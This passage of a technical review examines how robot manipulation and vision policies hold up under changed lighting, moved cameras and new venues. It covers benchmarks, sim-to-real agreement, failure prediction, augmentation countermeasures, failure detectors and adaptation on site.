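Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs under changed lighting in *LIBERO-Plus*. The success rate fell by 6 percentage points for the most robust model and by 72 for the least robust. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the models.

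| Model | Has a wrist camera view | Normal | Light changed | External camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | No | 77 | 4 | 1 |
| Nora | No | 88 | 31 | 4 |
| WorldVLA | No | 79 | 29 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, external view only | No | 95 | 68 | 17 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97 | 86 | 60 |

The final suite has 10,030 task variants. *DIVA* (2026), which tests a policy on the suite, counts 1,142 lighting variants and notes that the official rules forbid training on any of the changed scenes. Policies have improved since the suite appeared. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98% success under changed light and 70% with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87% and 61%. These policies, like most of the earlier ones, do worse with a moved camera than under changed light.

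LIBERO-Plus also sorts its variants into five difficulty levels by how often four models succeeded on them. This helps separate strong policies from weak ones, but a "level 5" light is only one under which those four models did badly, and it could be physically less severe than a "level 3" light. RoboCasa-Shift avoids this problem because its levels are physical amounts that do not depend on any policy.

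### Several changes at once

A new hall usually changes the light, the background and the camera's alignment together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each change and each pair. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is a covariance, which simplifies to

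Δ = (s₁₁ s₀₀ − s₁₀ s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

The interaction between a change of light and a moved camera is zero if each removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. With the rates in the table, the change of light leaves 86/97 of the successes and the moved camera leaves 60/97. With no interaction, the two together would leave a success rate of about 53%.

The measured values of Δ were consistently negative, so pairs of changes did more harm than this rule predicts. A team that tests light and camera position separately will probably underestimate the effect of a venue that changes both.

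### Why the results differ

Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, also found that light had little effect. They tested π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5, all trained on the DROID recordings, in simulation. Light ranked 14th of 15 factors by the root-mean-square difference between scores with and without the change, over 30 combinations of model and task. This measure counts gains as well as losses, and chance variation increases it. If single rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1, two scores, each averaged over 25 rollouts, typically differ by about 0.11 even when the change has no effect. All the purely visual factors had values of at least 0.12, but with this much noise the true effect of light could be very small.

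| Suite | Training data | Change of light | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumacay and colleagues | Simulated | Random lamp colour | Among the most harmful of 14 factors |
| Fei and colleagues | Simulated demonstrations of the tasks | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | Loss of 6 to 72 points |
| Sedlacek and colleagues | Real | Random colour and intensity | 14th of 15 factors |
| *RoboLab* | Real | Colour, shadows, 500-fold intensity | 90 to 100% success for π0.5, 0 to 70% for π0 |
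| Wang and colleagues | Simulated | Intensity down to 0.4 | No clear loss |

Differences between policies explain a large part of the disagreement. LIBERO-Plus tested all the models on the same kinds of tasks and lighting, and their losses still differed by up to 66 points. The wrist camera seems to be one reason. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points under changed lighting with a wrist view and 27 points without one.

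Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black ones. Success fell almost to zero when all views were black, but three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of rollouts when only the external view was. The team suggests that light mainly affects the external view, while the close-up from the wrist stays fairly stable. Changing the light in one view at a time would test this. But a wrist camera alone is not enough, since the robot in the RoboLight experiments had one and still often missed the cubes.

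Pretraining may help too. Sedlacek and colleagues suspect that light had little effect in their tests because the DROID recordings come from many places and the models build on networks pretrained on internet images. But OpenVLA also builds on such a network, and it lost 72 points. In The Colosseum, two of the methods whose performance fell most under coloured light used image encoders pretrained on real pictures. π0 and π0.5 were both trained on DROID before RoboLab's tests, but their results under shadows were very different. None of these studies varied the pretraining while keeping the rest of the policy the same, so its contribution is unknown.

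Automatic exposure could explain some of RoboLab's results. With fixed exposure, a white surface with a pixel value of 255 on a linear scale would drop to about 0.5, or nearly black, if the light became 500 times weaker. A policy that succeeds in 90% of rollouts must be receiving brighter images than that. The 500-fold range may also include light brighter than normal, which would make the dimmest setting less extreme.

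The renderer may also have brightened the image. NVIDIA's documentation lists automatic exposure as an option in its RTX renderer, but it is unclear whether RoboLab's tests used it. This explanation does not apply to RoboCasa-Shift, which uses a different renderer and whose images did become darker at each level.

Bad light may also lower success rates more on precise tasks. A banana can land almost anywhere in a bowl, whereas some tasks in The Colosseum, such as fitting a part onto a square peg, leave little room for error. A fair test would keep the policy and the light the same and vary only the size of the bowl or the gap around the peg, but none of the five suites does this.

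Studies also define a change of light differently. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) multiplies all pixel values by 0.5, both in simulation and on the real robot. Cameras usually compress brightness, so halving the pixel values corresponds to reducing the light to about 22% of its original level, whereas halving the light reduces the pixel values only to about 73% of theirs. Two studies that both "halve the light" could therefore test very different images.

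RoboCasa-Shift reduces the light by a factor of 2.5 at most and does not change its colour or direction, whereas RoboCup's 2017 rules allowed almost a tenfold difference in brightness within one field. RoboCasa-Shift's result therefore provides little evidence about coloured lamps or a strip of sunlight, and none of the five suites includes flickering lamps.

In its camera tests, LIBERO-Plus turns the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, about as much as RoboCasa-Shift does, but it also moves the camera up to twice as far away and to quite different sides of the scene. These moves probably explain part of its much larger losses.

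The policy and the kind of light together probably account for most of the disagreement. The evidence for the wrist camera's role is fairly good, but the roles of pretraining, exposure and precision are still guesses.

### Agreement with physical robots

Most checks of a simulator compare success rates in simulation and on real robots. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. The results look good overall:

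- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 real trials from RoboArena, a network of labs that compares policies on physical robots. For opening and closing things, the correlation was also positive but less certain.
- *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.74 for all tasks.
- Sedlacek and colleagues compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts and found strong agreement, both overall and under individual changes.
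- *RoboLab* ranks four policies in the same order as RoboArena. Two unrelated rankings of four policies would agree completely 1 time in 24.

However, a simulator can rank policies correctly and still misestimate the effect of light. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of simulated rollouts and in 50%, 30% and 10% of real ones. The correlation is perfect, but the simulator overestimates every success rate by 30 percentage points. Similarly, the Delft racing team's simulator predicted far fewer crashes than the team's drones had in Abu Dhabi.

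Success rates don't show whether a robot behaves the same way in simulation as in reality. In one *X2Real* task, the policy succeeded in 100% of real rollouts and 80% of simulated ones, but the robot moved differently in simulation than in reality.

The Colosseum provides the most direct comparison of simulated and real tests under changed light. Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four of the tasks with 3D-printed objects and shone a colour-changing spotlight on them. They compared two copies of PerAct, a method that builds a three-dimensional model of the scene, with one trained and tested in simulation and the other in the real world. Under changed light, the two copies' average success rates differed by less than 5 percentage points.

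Across individual runs, a straight-line fit between simulated and real results explained at least 74% of the variation for light (R² ≥ 0.74) and 61% over all factors (R² = 0.61, a correlation of 0.78). This is encouraging, but it covers one old method on four tasks, and the real tests included only two variations of each factor.

Physical tests also give some support to REALM's finding that light matters less than clutter. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin et al. (2026) trained policies in simulation and ran them on real arms. Among the changes they tried, light had the smallest effect on success and extra objects on the table had the largest.

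To find out whether changes in simulated lighting reduce performance as much as changes in real lighting, researchers need to run the same policy on matching tasks in simulation and the real world, and vary the lighting in both. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a platform for such tests, with nine matched tasks and changes in lighting, blur and contrast.

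### Predicting failures from edited images

Building an accurate simulation of a new place can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict failures from edited photographs instead. Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses. Their method, RoboART, needs no physical trials under the new condition:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary runs and ask an image-editing model to change one thing, such as the colour of the light. It makes four versions of each image, and a second model picks the best or rejects them all.
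2. Feed each edited image to the policy and record the list of numbers, called an embedding, that the policy computes from it.
3. Measure how far this embedding is from the most similar embeddings of ordinary training images.
4. Count the image as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold.
5. Predict that the success rate equals the share of images that are not abnormal.

The team sets the threshold using the policy's known success rate. Suppose the policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary runs and the team has 100 ordinary images it did not use for training. The team sorts them by distance and sets the threshold at the distance of the 66th, so about a third of ordinary images count as abnormal. If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

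Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 physical trials with two policies. They tested 12 changes, including red, green and blue light, coloured tables, extra objects and a higher or lower table. The predicted success rates were off by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The predicted ranking of the changes correlated with the actual ranking at 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second.

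The method correctly predicted that a change of a few centimetres in table height would reduce performance much more than a person standing nearby would. In the physical trials, the new height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

Majumdar and colleagues consider even the larger error, 0.19, to be roughly within the noise of the physical trials, but that seems right only for the smaller error, 0.10. With 20 rollouts and a true success rate of 40%, a perfect prediction would differ from the measured rate by about 0.09 on average. The smaller error is close to that average, and the larger is about twice as large.

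The lighting edits changed the scene's colour but not its shadows, so the method could miss the kind of harm that an extra lamp caused in the humanoid tests. The editing model also changed the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added object might not look the same in both.

The prediction uses only the first image of each run, so it can miss problems that appear once the robot starts to move. It also counts the most unusual third of ordinary images as failures, though the actual failures may have had other causes, such as an object slipping out of the gripper. The same distance could be used during a run to warn that something looks unfamiliar.

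### Searching for the worst conditions

RoboART checks a list of conditions written by a person, so it cannot find a weakness that nobody thought of. Majumdar and colleagues propose repeating the process, each time adding conditions similar to those with the worst predicted performance, but they did not test this. RoboLab's method could also help find weaknesses if it were applied to failed runs instead of successful ones. It would then show which camera positions or lighting levels are associated with failure, but only within the range tried in the simulator.

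Learned world models are another possible way to test a policy without a robot. These models predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions, so a policy can carry out a whole task inside them. Sedlacek and colleagues point out that the predicted movements are not guaranteed to obey the laws of physics, and that a researcher cannot precisely set the light or an object's weight or position, as they could in an ordinary simulator. A request for dimmer light might therefore also change the table or move the cup, and the researcher would not know which change had caused a failure.

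## Trials of countermeasures

Researchers can test a countermeasure by measuring a policy three times: under normal conditions, under a new condition, and under the new condition with the countermeasure in place. If the three success rates are s₀, s₁ and s₂, the countermeasure recovers this share of the loss:

(s₂ − s₁) / (s₀ − s₁)

In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Diffusion Policy on simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task, and tested it on evenly darkened images and under the lighting variants of LIBERO-Plus. The table uses their figures to compare three countermeasures: colour jitter, which randomly alters the colours of training images; Zero-DCE, a network that brightens images before the policy receives them; and CARROT, their redesign of the policy's image encoder. Success rates are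 in percent, with the recovered share in brackets.

| Countermeasure | Normal light | Darkened images | LIBERO-Plus light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 44 | 41 |
| Colour jitter | – | 55 (25%) | 51 (22%) |
| Zero-DCE | 58 | 74 (70%) | 57 (34%) |
| CARROT | 88 | 79 (80%) | 70 (63%) |

Measuring only how much of the lost performance a countermeasure recovers can miss harm under normal conditions. Zero-DCE recovered most of the loss on darkened images but lowered success in normal light by 29 points. On a real robot arm in normal light, the policy succeeded in 3 of 30 rollouts with Zero-DCE and 26 of 30 without it.

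### Colour augmentation

Colour jitter is a form of data augmentation that takes little compute. During training, a program multiplies each image's brightness, contrast and saturation by random factors and shifts its hues, while the correct action stays the same. A network that relies on exact colours gets many of the altered images wrong, so training favours cues that the changes don't affect, such as shape.

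Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, tested jitter in simulation on three kinds of policy and four tasks, varying brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 20% either way. All versions used random cropping. The table shows how many percentage points each version's success rate in changed scenes fell below that of the cropping-only version in normal scenes. RoboSaGA is the team's own method.

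| Change | Cropping only | With jitter | With RoboSaGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 39 | 10 | 1 |
| Light and shadows | 56 | 33 | 5 |
| Background | 72 | 64 | 19 |
| Extra objects | 48 | 46 | 10 |

Jitter worked well against simple changes in lighting but much less well against shadows. It changes the whole image by the same factors, so it never produces a training image with a new dark edge across the table. It also adds no new textures or objects, which explains the results in the last two rows. The comparison may slightly understate jitter's benefit, because the team used it only in 50 extra rounds at the end of training.

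RoboSaGA blends unrelated pictures into the training images, most strongly where a pixel has little influence on the network's output. For a pixel x, an unrelated pixel x₀ and an influence s between 0 and 0.8, the new value is

x* = s · x + (1 − s) · x₀

Suppose x is 200 and x₀ is 50. A pixel on the object, with s = 0.8, becomes 170 and stays recognisable. A pixel on the wall, with s = 0.1, becomes 65 and mostly shows the unrelated picture. In trials on a real arm, RoboSaGA reduced the average loss from 71 points to 5, but those trials changed only the background and the objects on the table.

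Jitter did much worse under real lamps. In *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple policy on 200 demonstrations in white light and tested it on two tasks under six other lights, with 20 rollouts per combination. The policy completed 21 of 240 rollouts with cropping alone and 11 with jitter added. All of these successes came in dim light, and none came under strong side light, a blue highlight, or pure red, green or blue light. Jitter did help the arm reach the object more often.

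The team's own method, RoLight, generates new lighting for existing recordings:

1. Estimate the shape, colour and shininess of everything in the first frame.
2. Render that frame under a new set of lamps.
3. Use a video model to carry the new light through the rest of the recording. The recorded actions stay the same.

With 60 relit recordings added to its training data, the policy completed 48 of 240 rollouts, 45 of them under the three everyday lights (side, highlight and dim). The paper's headline gain of 39 points is larger than the gain in completed rollouts because it also counts reaching the object. The team had modelled the added light on the six test conditions, so the result shows only how well a policy can prepare for a venue whose lighting is known in advance. Under the intense coloured lamps, the plastic objects still produced reflections that the generated images lacked, and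 the gripper often stopped just above the objects.

Varying one feature of the training data can also help a policy handle changes in another. *RoboAug* (2026) describes policies trained with new backgrounds but no new lighting. On one task under unfamiliar light, they succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 30% for an earlier augmentation method. That task is an example chosen from ten, so the typical gain may be smaller.

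### Building tolerance into the network

CARROT guarantees that visual features stay the same under certain uniform changes in brightness, so the policy does not have to learn to ignore these changes from varied examples. It makes eight copies of each image, with brightness shifted in equal steps around a closed loop, and processes them all with the same filters. At each place in the image, it keeps only the largest response among the copies. If the whole image darkens by exactly one step, the same copies appear in a different order, so the largest response stays the same. The guarantee fails if the shift pushes some pixels past black or white, and it does not cover changes in the colour of the light.

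Yang and colleagues also tried ordinary augmentation with the same brightness shifts. On one of their three groups of tasks, the success rate under LIBERO-Plus lighting was 28% without a countermeasure, 51% with jitter, 57% with brightness-shift augmentation and 72% with CARROT. Adding demonstrations recorded in the original light barely helped the standard policy. CARROT did better under changed light with 10 demonstrations per task than the standard policy with 50.

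In a physical test, the team replaced the laboratory's overhead light with dimmer lamps shining from one side. The standard policy fell from 26 successes in 30 rollouts to 7, and CARROT fell from 26 to 22. The difference between 7 and 22 is very unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.001). The team did not test jitter on the real arm, so only the simulation results support CARROT's advantage over augmentation.

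### Domain randomisation

Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, describe a robot bicycle that rides a mountain-bike trail in Zurich. They trained its riding policy in simulation using domain randomisation, randomly varying friction, the robot's mass and the pushes it received.

Policies trained without randomisation did no worse in simulation. On the hardest simulated trails, the robot survived 88% of runs without randomisation and 78% with it. A team relying on simulator scores alone would have dropped randomisation, but on the physical robot, policies trained without it vibrated strongly and fell at once.

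Randomisation does not prevent every failure. The friction coefficient ranged from 0.5 to 1.2 in training, but on the real trail, 20 of the 67 falls the team analysed began with a wheel slipping on dry gravel. The gravel may have been more slippery than anything in that range, or the policy may have handled the low end of that range badly. In another 14 falls, the robot hit roots, thin trunks or other narrow obstacles that were too small to appear in its height map, so a wider range of simulated trails would not help.

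This experiment varied the physics, not the images. For racing drones, the Delft team randomised the colours in GateNet's training images but did not report results for a version trained without that step.

### SPQR's ball detector

The soccer team SPQR tried to get more from images without labelling them all by hand. Lin, Affinita and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Feature Extraction for Enhanced Ball Detection on Soccer Robots*, won the best paper award at the RoboCup 2025 symposium for this method:

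1. Take every 20th frame from the robots' match recordings, about 14,000 images in all.
2. Let YOLO-World, a large pretrained detector, draw boxes around the ball and the robots. People then correct the boxes.
3. Train a small network on pretext tasks, which are exercises whose answers come from the images or from YOLO-World's boxes. In one, the network restores the colours of a grey image. In another, it predicts where the edges are. In the third, it learns to give two ball patches similar features and a patch without a ball different ones.
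4. In one version, also use meta-learning. The network practises adapting to small sets of images, for instance with different light or camera angles, until a few training steps are enough for each new set.
5. Train the network on labelled images to decide whether a patch contains a ball and to draw a tight circle around it.

The third pretext task uses an anchor patch a with a ball, another ball patch p and a patch n without one. Its penalty is

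L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

where d is the distance between two patches' features and m is a safety margin. With distances of 0.5 to the other ball and 0.6 to the empty patch, and a margin of 0.2, the penalty is 0.1. It reaches zero once the empty patch is at least 0.2 further away than the other ball.

The team compared these starting points with random initial weights in a network of the same design. F1 combines missed balls and false detections in one score, and overlap measures how closely the predicted ball area matches the true one.

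| Starting point | F1 | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.890 | 0.957 | 0.796 |
| Restoring colours | 0.897 | 0.959 | 0.808 |
| Predicting edges | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.803 |
| Comparing patches | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.790 |
| Meta-learning | 0.904 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The gains are small, and overlap fell for two of the four methods. On a score that counts only closely placed detections, the meta-learning version reached 0.415, compared with 0.385 for the random start. Lin and colleagues report only one figure for each method, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

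The researchers did not test the two claims most useful to a travelling team. The meta-learning version reached its best results in fewer rounds of training, and they suggest that it may therefore need fewer labelled images. Checking this would require training both versions on different numbers of images, say 200, 1,000 and 5,000. They also did not hold out a venue from training to test the detector on.

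Affinita spoke favourably to Robohub about the detector at RoboCup 2025, but this was an impression rather than a measurement, so it does not settle either claim. Because step 2 requires manual correction, the method reduces labelling work but does not remove it.

### Adaptation on site

Other teams wait until they have images from the venue. Jenelten and colleagues designed the bicycle robot's vision so that very little of it needs retraining. A large pretrained network, which they never change, turns each camera image into features. A small decoder with about 100,000 parameters then labels each pixel as trail or another kind of surface. The robot combines these labels with laser range measurements in a map of the ground ahead. Adapting to a new place takes four steps:

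1. Record about five minutes of video.
2. Sort the frames into 20 groups of similar images and keep the most typical one from each. This takes two minutes.
3. Have SAM 3, a model that outlines objects named in a text prompt, mark the surfaces. A person removes wrong outlines. This takes less than five minutes.
4. Retrain the decoder on the robot's own computer, in about four minutes.

The team scores each class of surface by dividing the area where prediction and label agree by the total area covered by either, then averages across classes. On the team's own trail, a decoder trained on 20 images scored 82.6% and one trained on all 28,763 scored 90.0%, so most of the performance came from very few labels. At a snowfield, a building and an ice cave, decoders trained on 16 images scored 91%, 89% and 77%, but these scores are rough because each comes from only four test images from the same recording.

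The team had to retrain even before any change of venue. Between 8 and 24 April, trees and grasses along the trail grew leaves and flowers. The share of the driven path that the robot marked as impassable rose from 3% to 12%. On the lower trail, the median run shrank from 77 metres to 25, and the team stopped testing after ten runs. It recorded new video, retrained the decoder and added a program that fills gaps in the map. On 8 May, the median run was 74 metres.

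Jenelten and colleagues conclude that "cheap in-field adaptation proved essential". Performance recovered, but they changed the decoder and the gap-filling together, so the new images may account for only part of the recovery. Running the old and new decoders on the same May recordings, with gap-filling on for both, would show how much.

Images from one visit may also show only one lighting condition. For example, the door detectors adapted to a building by day lost much of their advantage at night. A soccer team whose field is under a window therefore needs training images from both morning and evening.

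Retraining does not help if the camera has moved. Suppose a camera is one metre above the ground, and the software places a ball at 2.09 metres when the measured distance is 2.00. The true angle below the horizontal is arctan(1/2.00), or 26.6°, but the software's estimate corresponds to arctan(1/2.09), or 25.6°. If only the tilt is wrong, the team can correct it by one degree without labelling any images. The Delft drone team did something similar with recorded flights, using the known positions of the gates.

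### Detecting failure during a run

A robot can also watch for signs that its policy is about to fail. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, built such a detector for VLAs:

1. Run the VLA many times, record its internal features at every step and label each rollout as a success or a failure.
2. Train a small network to turn the features at time t into a risk score rₜ.
3. From a separate set of successful rollouts, calculate a threshold δₜ for each moment. A setting α controls how many such rollouts may cross it.
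4. Raise an alarm when rₜ > δₜ.

With α = 0.1, about 10% of successful rollouts should cause false alarms if conditions match those used to set the threshold. At a new venue, they do not match. The earlier method SAFE uses only ordinary rollouts. To train the network and set the threshold, SAFECAST adds rollouts with reworded instructions and rollouts with altered scenes, such as extra objects on the table.

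The paper reports F1 scores instead of a single pair of detection and false-alarm rates, but one simulation test contains enough information to estimate them. The VLA π0 failed in 860 of 2,406 rollouts, and the team notes that nearly all its detectors caught every π0 failure at every setting. If a detector misses nothing, its number of false alarms is

2 × 860 × (1/F1 − 1)

At α = 0.1, SAFECAST had an F1 score of 0.895 and SAFE had 0.807. SAFECAST therefore raised false alarms in about 200 of the 1,546 successful rollouts (13%), and SAFE in about 410 (27%). Halving the false alarms without missing failures is a substantial improvement, but these rates do not measure whether the alarms came early enough to act on.

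The results on a real arm were weaker. Averaged over the settings, SAFECAST had an F1 score of 0.54 for π0 and SAFE had 0.41, but an alarm that always went off would have scored 0.73. For a second VLA, π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81 and the constant alarm 0.77.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a larger area under the curve of detections against false alarms. The constant alarm scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5, so they apparently measure the area only over the false-alarm rates their settings produced. A detector that caught every failure without false alarms would also score 0 on that measure, so the F1 scores are better evidence.

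When the team also varied the lighting, table surface and wording in the training data, the detectors generally did worse than with the original extra objects and paraphrases alone. The team warns that the detector may still fail under changes it was not trained on.

The bicycle robot has a simpler safeguard. Its decoder gives each pixel a confidence, and uncertain observations have less effect on the map. A map cell with value v and accumulated evidence W responds to a new observation o with confidence c as follows:

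v ← v + (o − v) · c / (c + W)

If a map cell has the value 1 (trail) and the maximum evidence of 4, a wrong observation of 0 with a confidence of 0.5 lowers the value only to 0.89. When the team switched this weighting off on an indoor track, errors from fast turns built up and corrupted the map.

An alarm is useful only if the robot has something safer to do, and a racing drone seldom does.

### Changing the venue instead

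Whoever controls the building can make the robot's task easier by clearly marking the course or off-limits areas. Jenelten and colleagues laid out an indoor track in high-contrast white fleece. With a decoder trained on 57 images, the bicycle rode 130 consecutive laps over nearly 15 minutes. Its longest run on the outdoor trail lasted 76 seconds. The indoor floor was also flat and free of plants, so the contrast explains only part of the difference. In a factory, the same vision system, trained on 80 images, guided a humanoid robot around forbidden areas marked with tape.

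Fixed lamps remove the changes caused by daylight, but a light meter reading is a poor guide to the images a robot receives. When Cowling cut the light more than elevenfold, the images barely darkened. Organisers would also have to control the colour and direction of the light, and teams would have to lock their camera settings. Printed markers give the robot a known pattern to find, but, according to guidance for the FIRST Tech Challenge, sunlight can wash them out.

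In a warehouse or factory, installing lamps and markers may well be cheaper and more reliable than improving the neural network. A visiting team can't make those changes to a competition venue, and RoboCup deliberately gave up controlled lighting.

### The argument over tuning to a venue

Critics of tuning say it can help a team win matches without making its robots more general. SPQR's team manager, Domenico Bloisi, told Robohub that other teams are "very specific" to RoboCup's field. His team wants robots that can play with different balls, outdoors, or with drink cans as goalposts, and he accepts that this makes winning harder.

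Specialisation may make the bicycle robot faster. In simulation, a policy trained on a digital copy of the upper trail averaged 5.6 m/s and completed every run. The general policy averaged 3.2 m/s on the real upper trail. This comparison mixes simulation with reality, but Jenelten and colleagues take such figures as evidence that "generalization costs speed". Indoors, the general policy was 11% slower in reality than in simulation. If the specialised policy slowed as much on the real trail, it would still average about 5 m/s, but nobody has tried it there.

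The same trail also shows the risk of memorising a course. After the team scanned the trail, someone rebuilt its slalom section as a row of waves. A policy that had memorised the old layout would have met an obstacle that was not in its training.

The reply to the critics is that fast adaptation is useful in itself. A farm robot will have to work in new fields and seasons, just as a soccer robot has to work in new halls. SPQR is already trying its ball detector on round fruit. A method that needs 20 labelled images at each site is general, unlike colour thresholds set by hand for one hall, even though each decoder it produces is specialised.

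This reply is convincing if the method works at many sites and someone has time to use it. The method does not help a robot that must work on arrival, or one whose surroundings change during a run. A competition could measure how well each robot works on arrival and how well it adapts by scoring it before its team has collected any images at the venue, and again after a fixed time for adaptation.

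The work may also take longer than the training time suggests. The bicycle team's procedure takes less than 15 minutes once the video exists, but the robot returned to the trail with its retrained decoder and new gap-filling program two weeks after the failed tests of 24 April.
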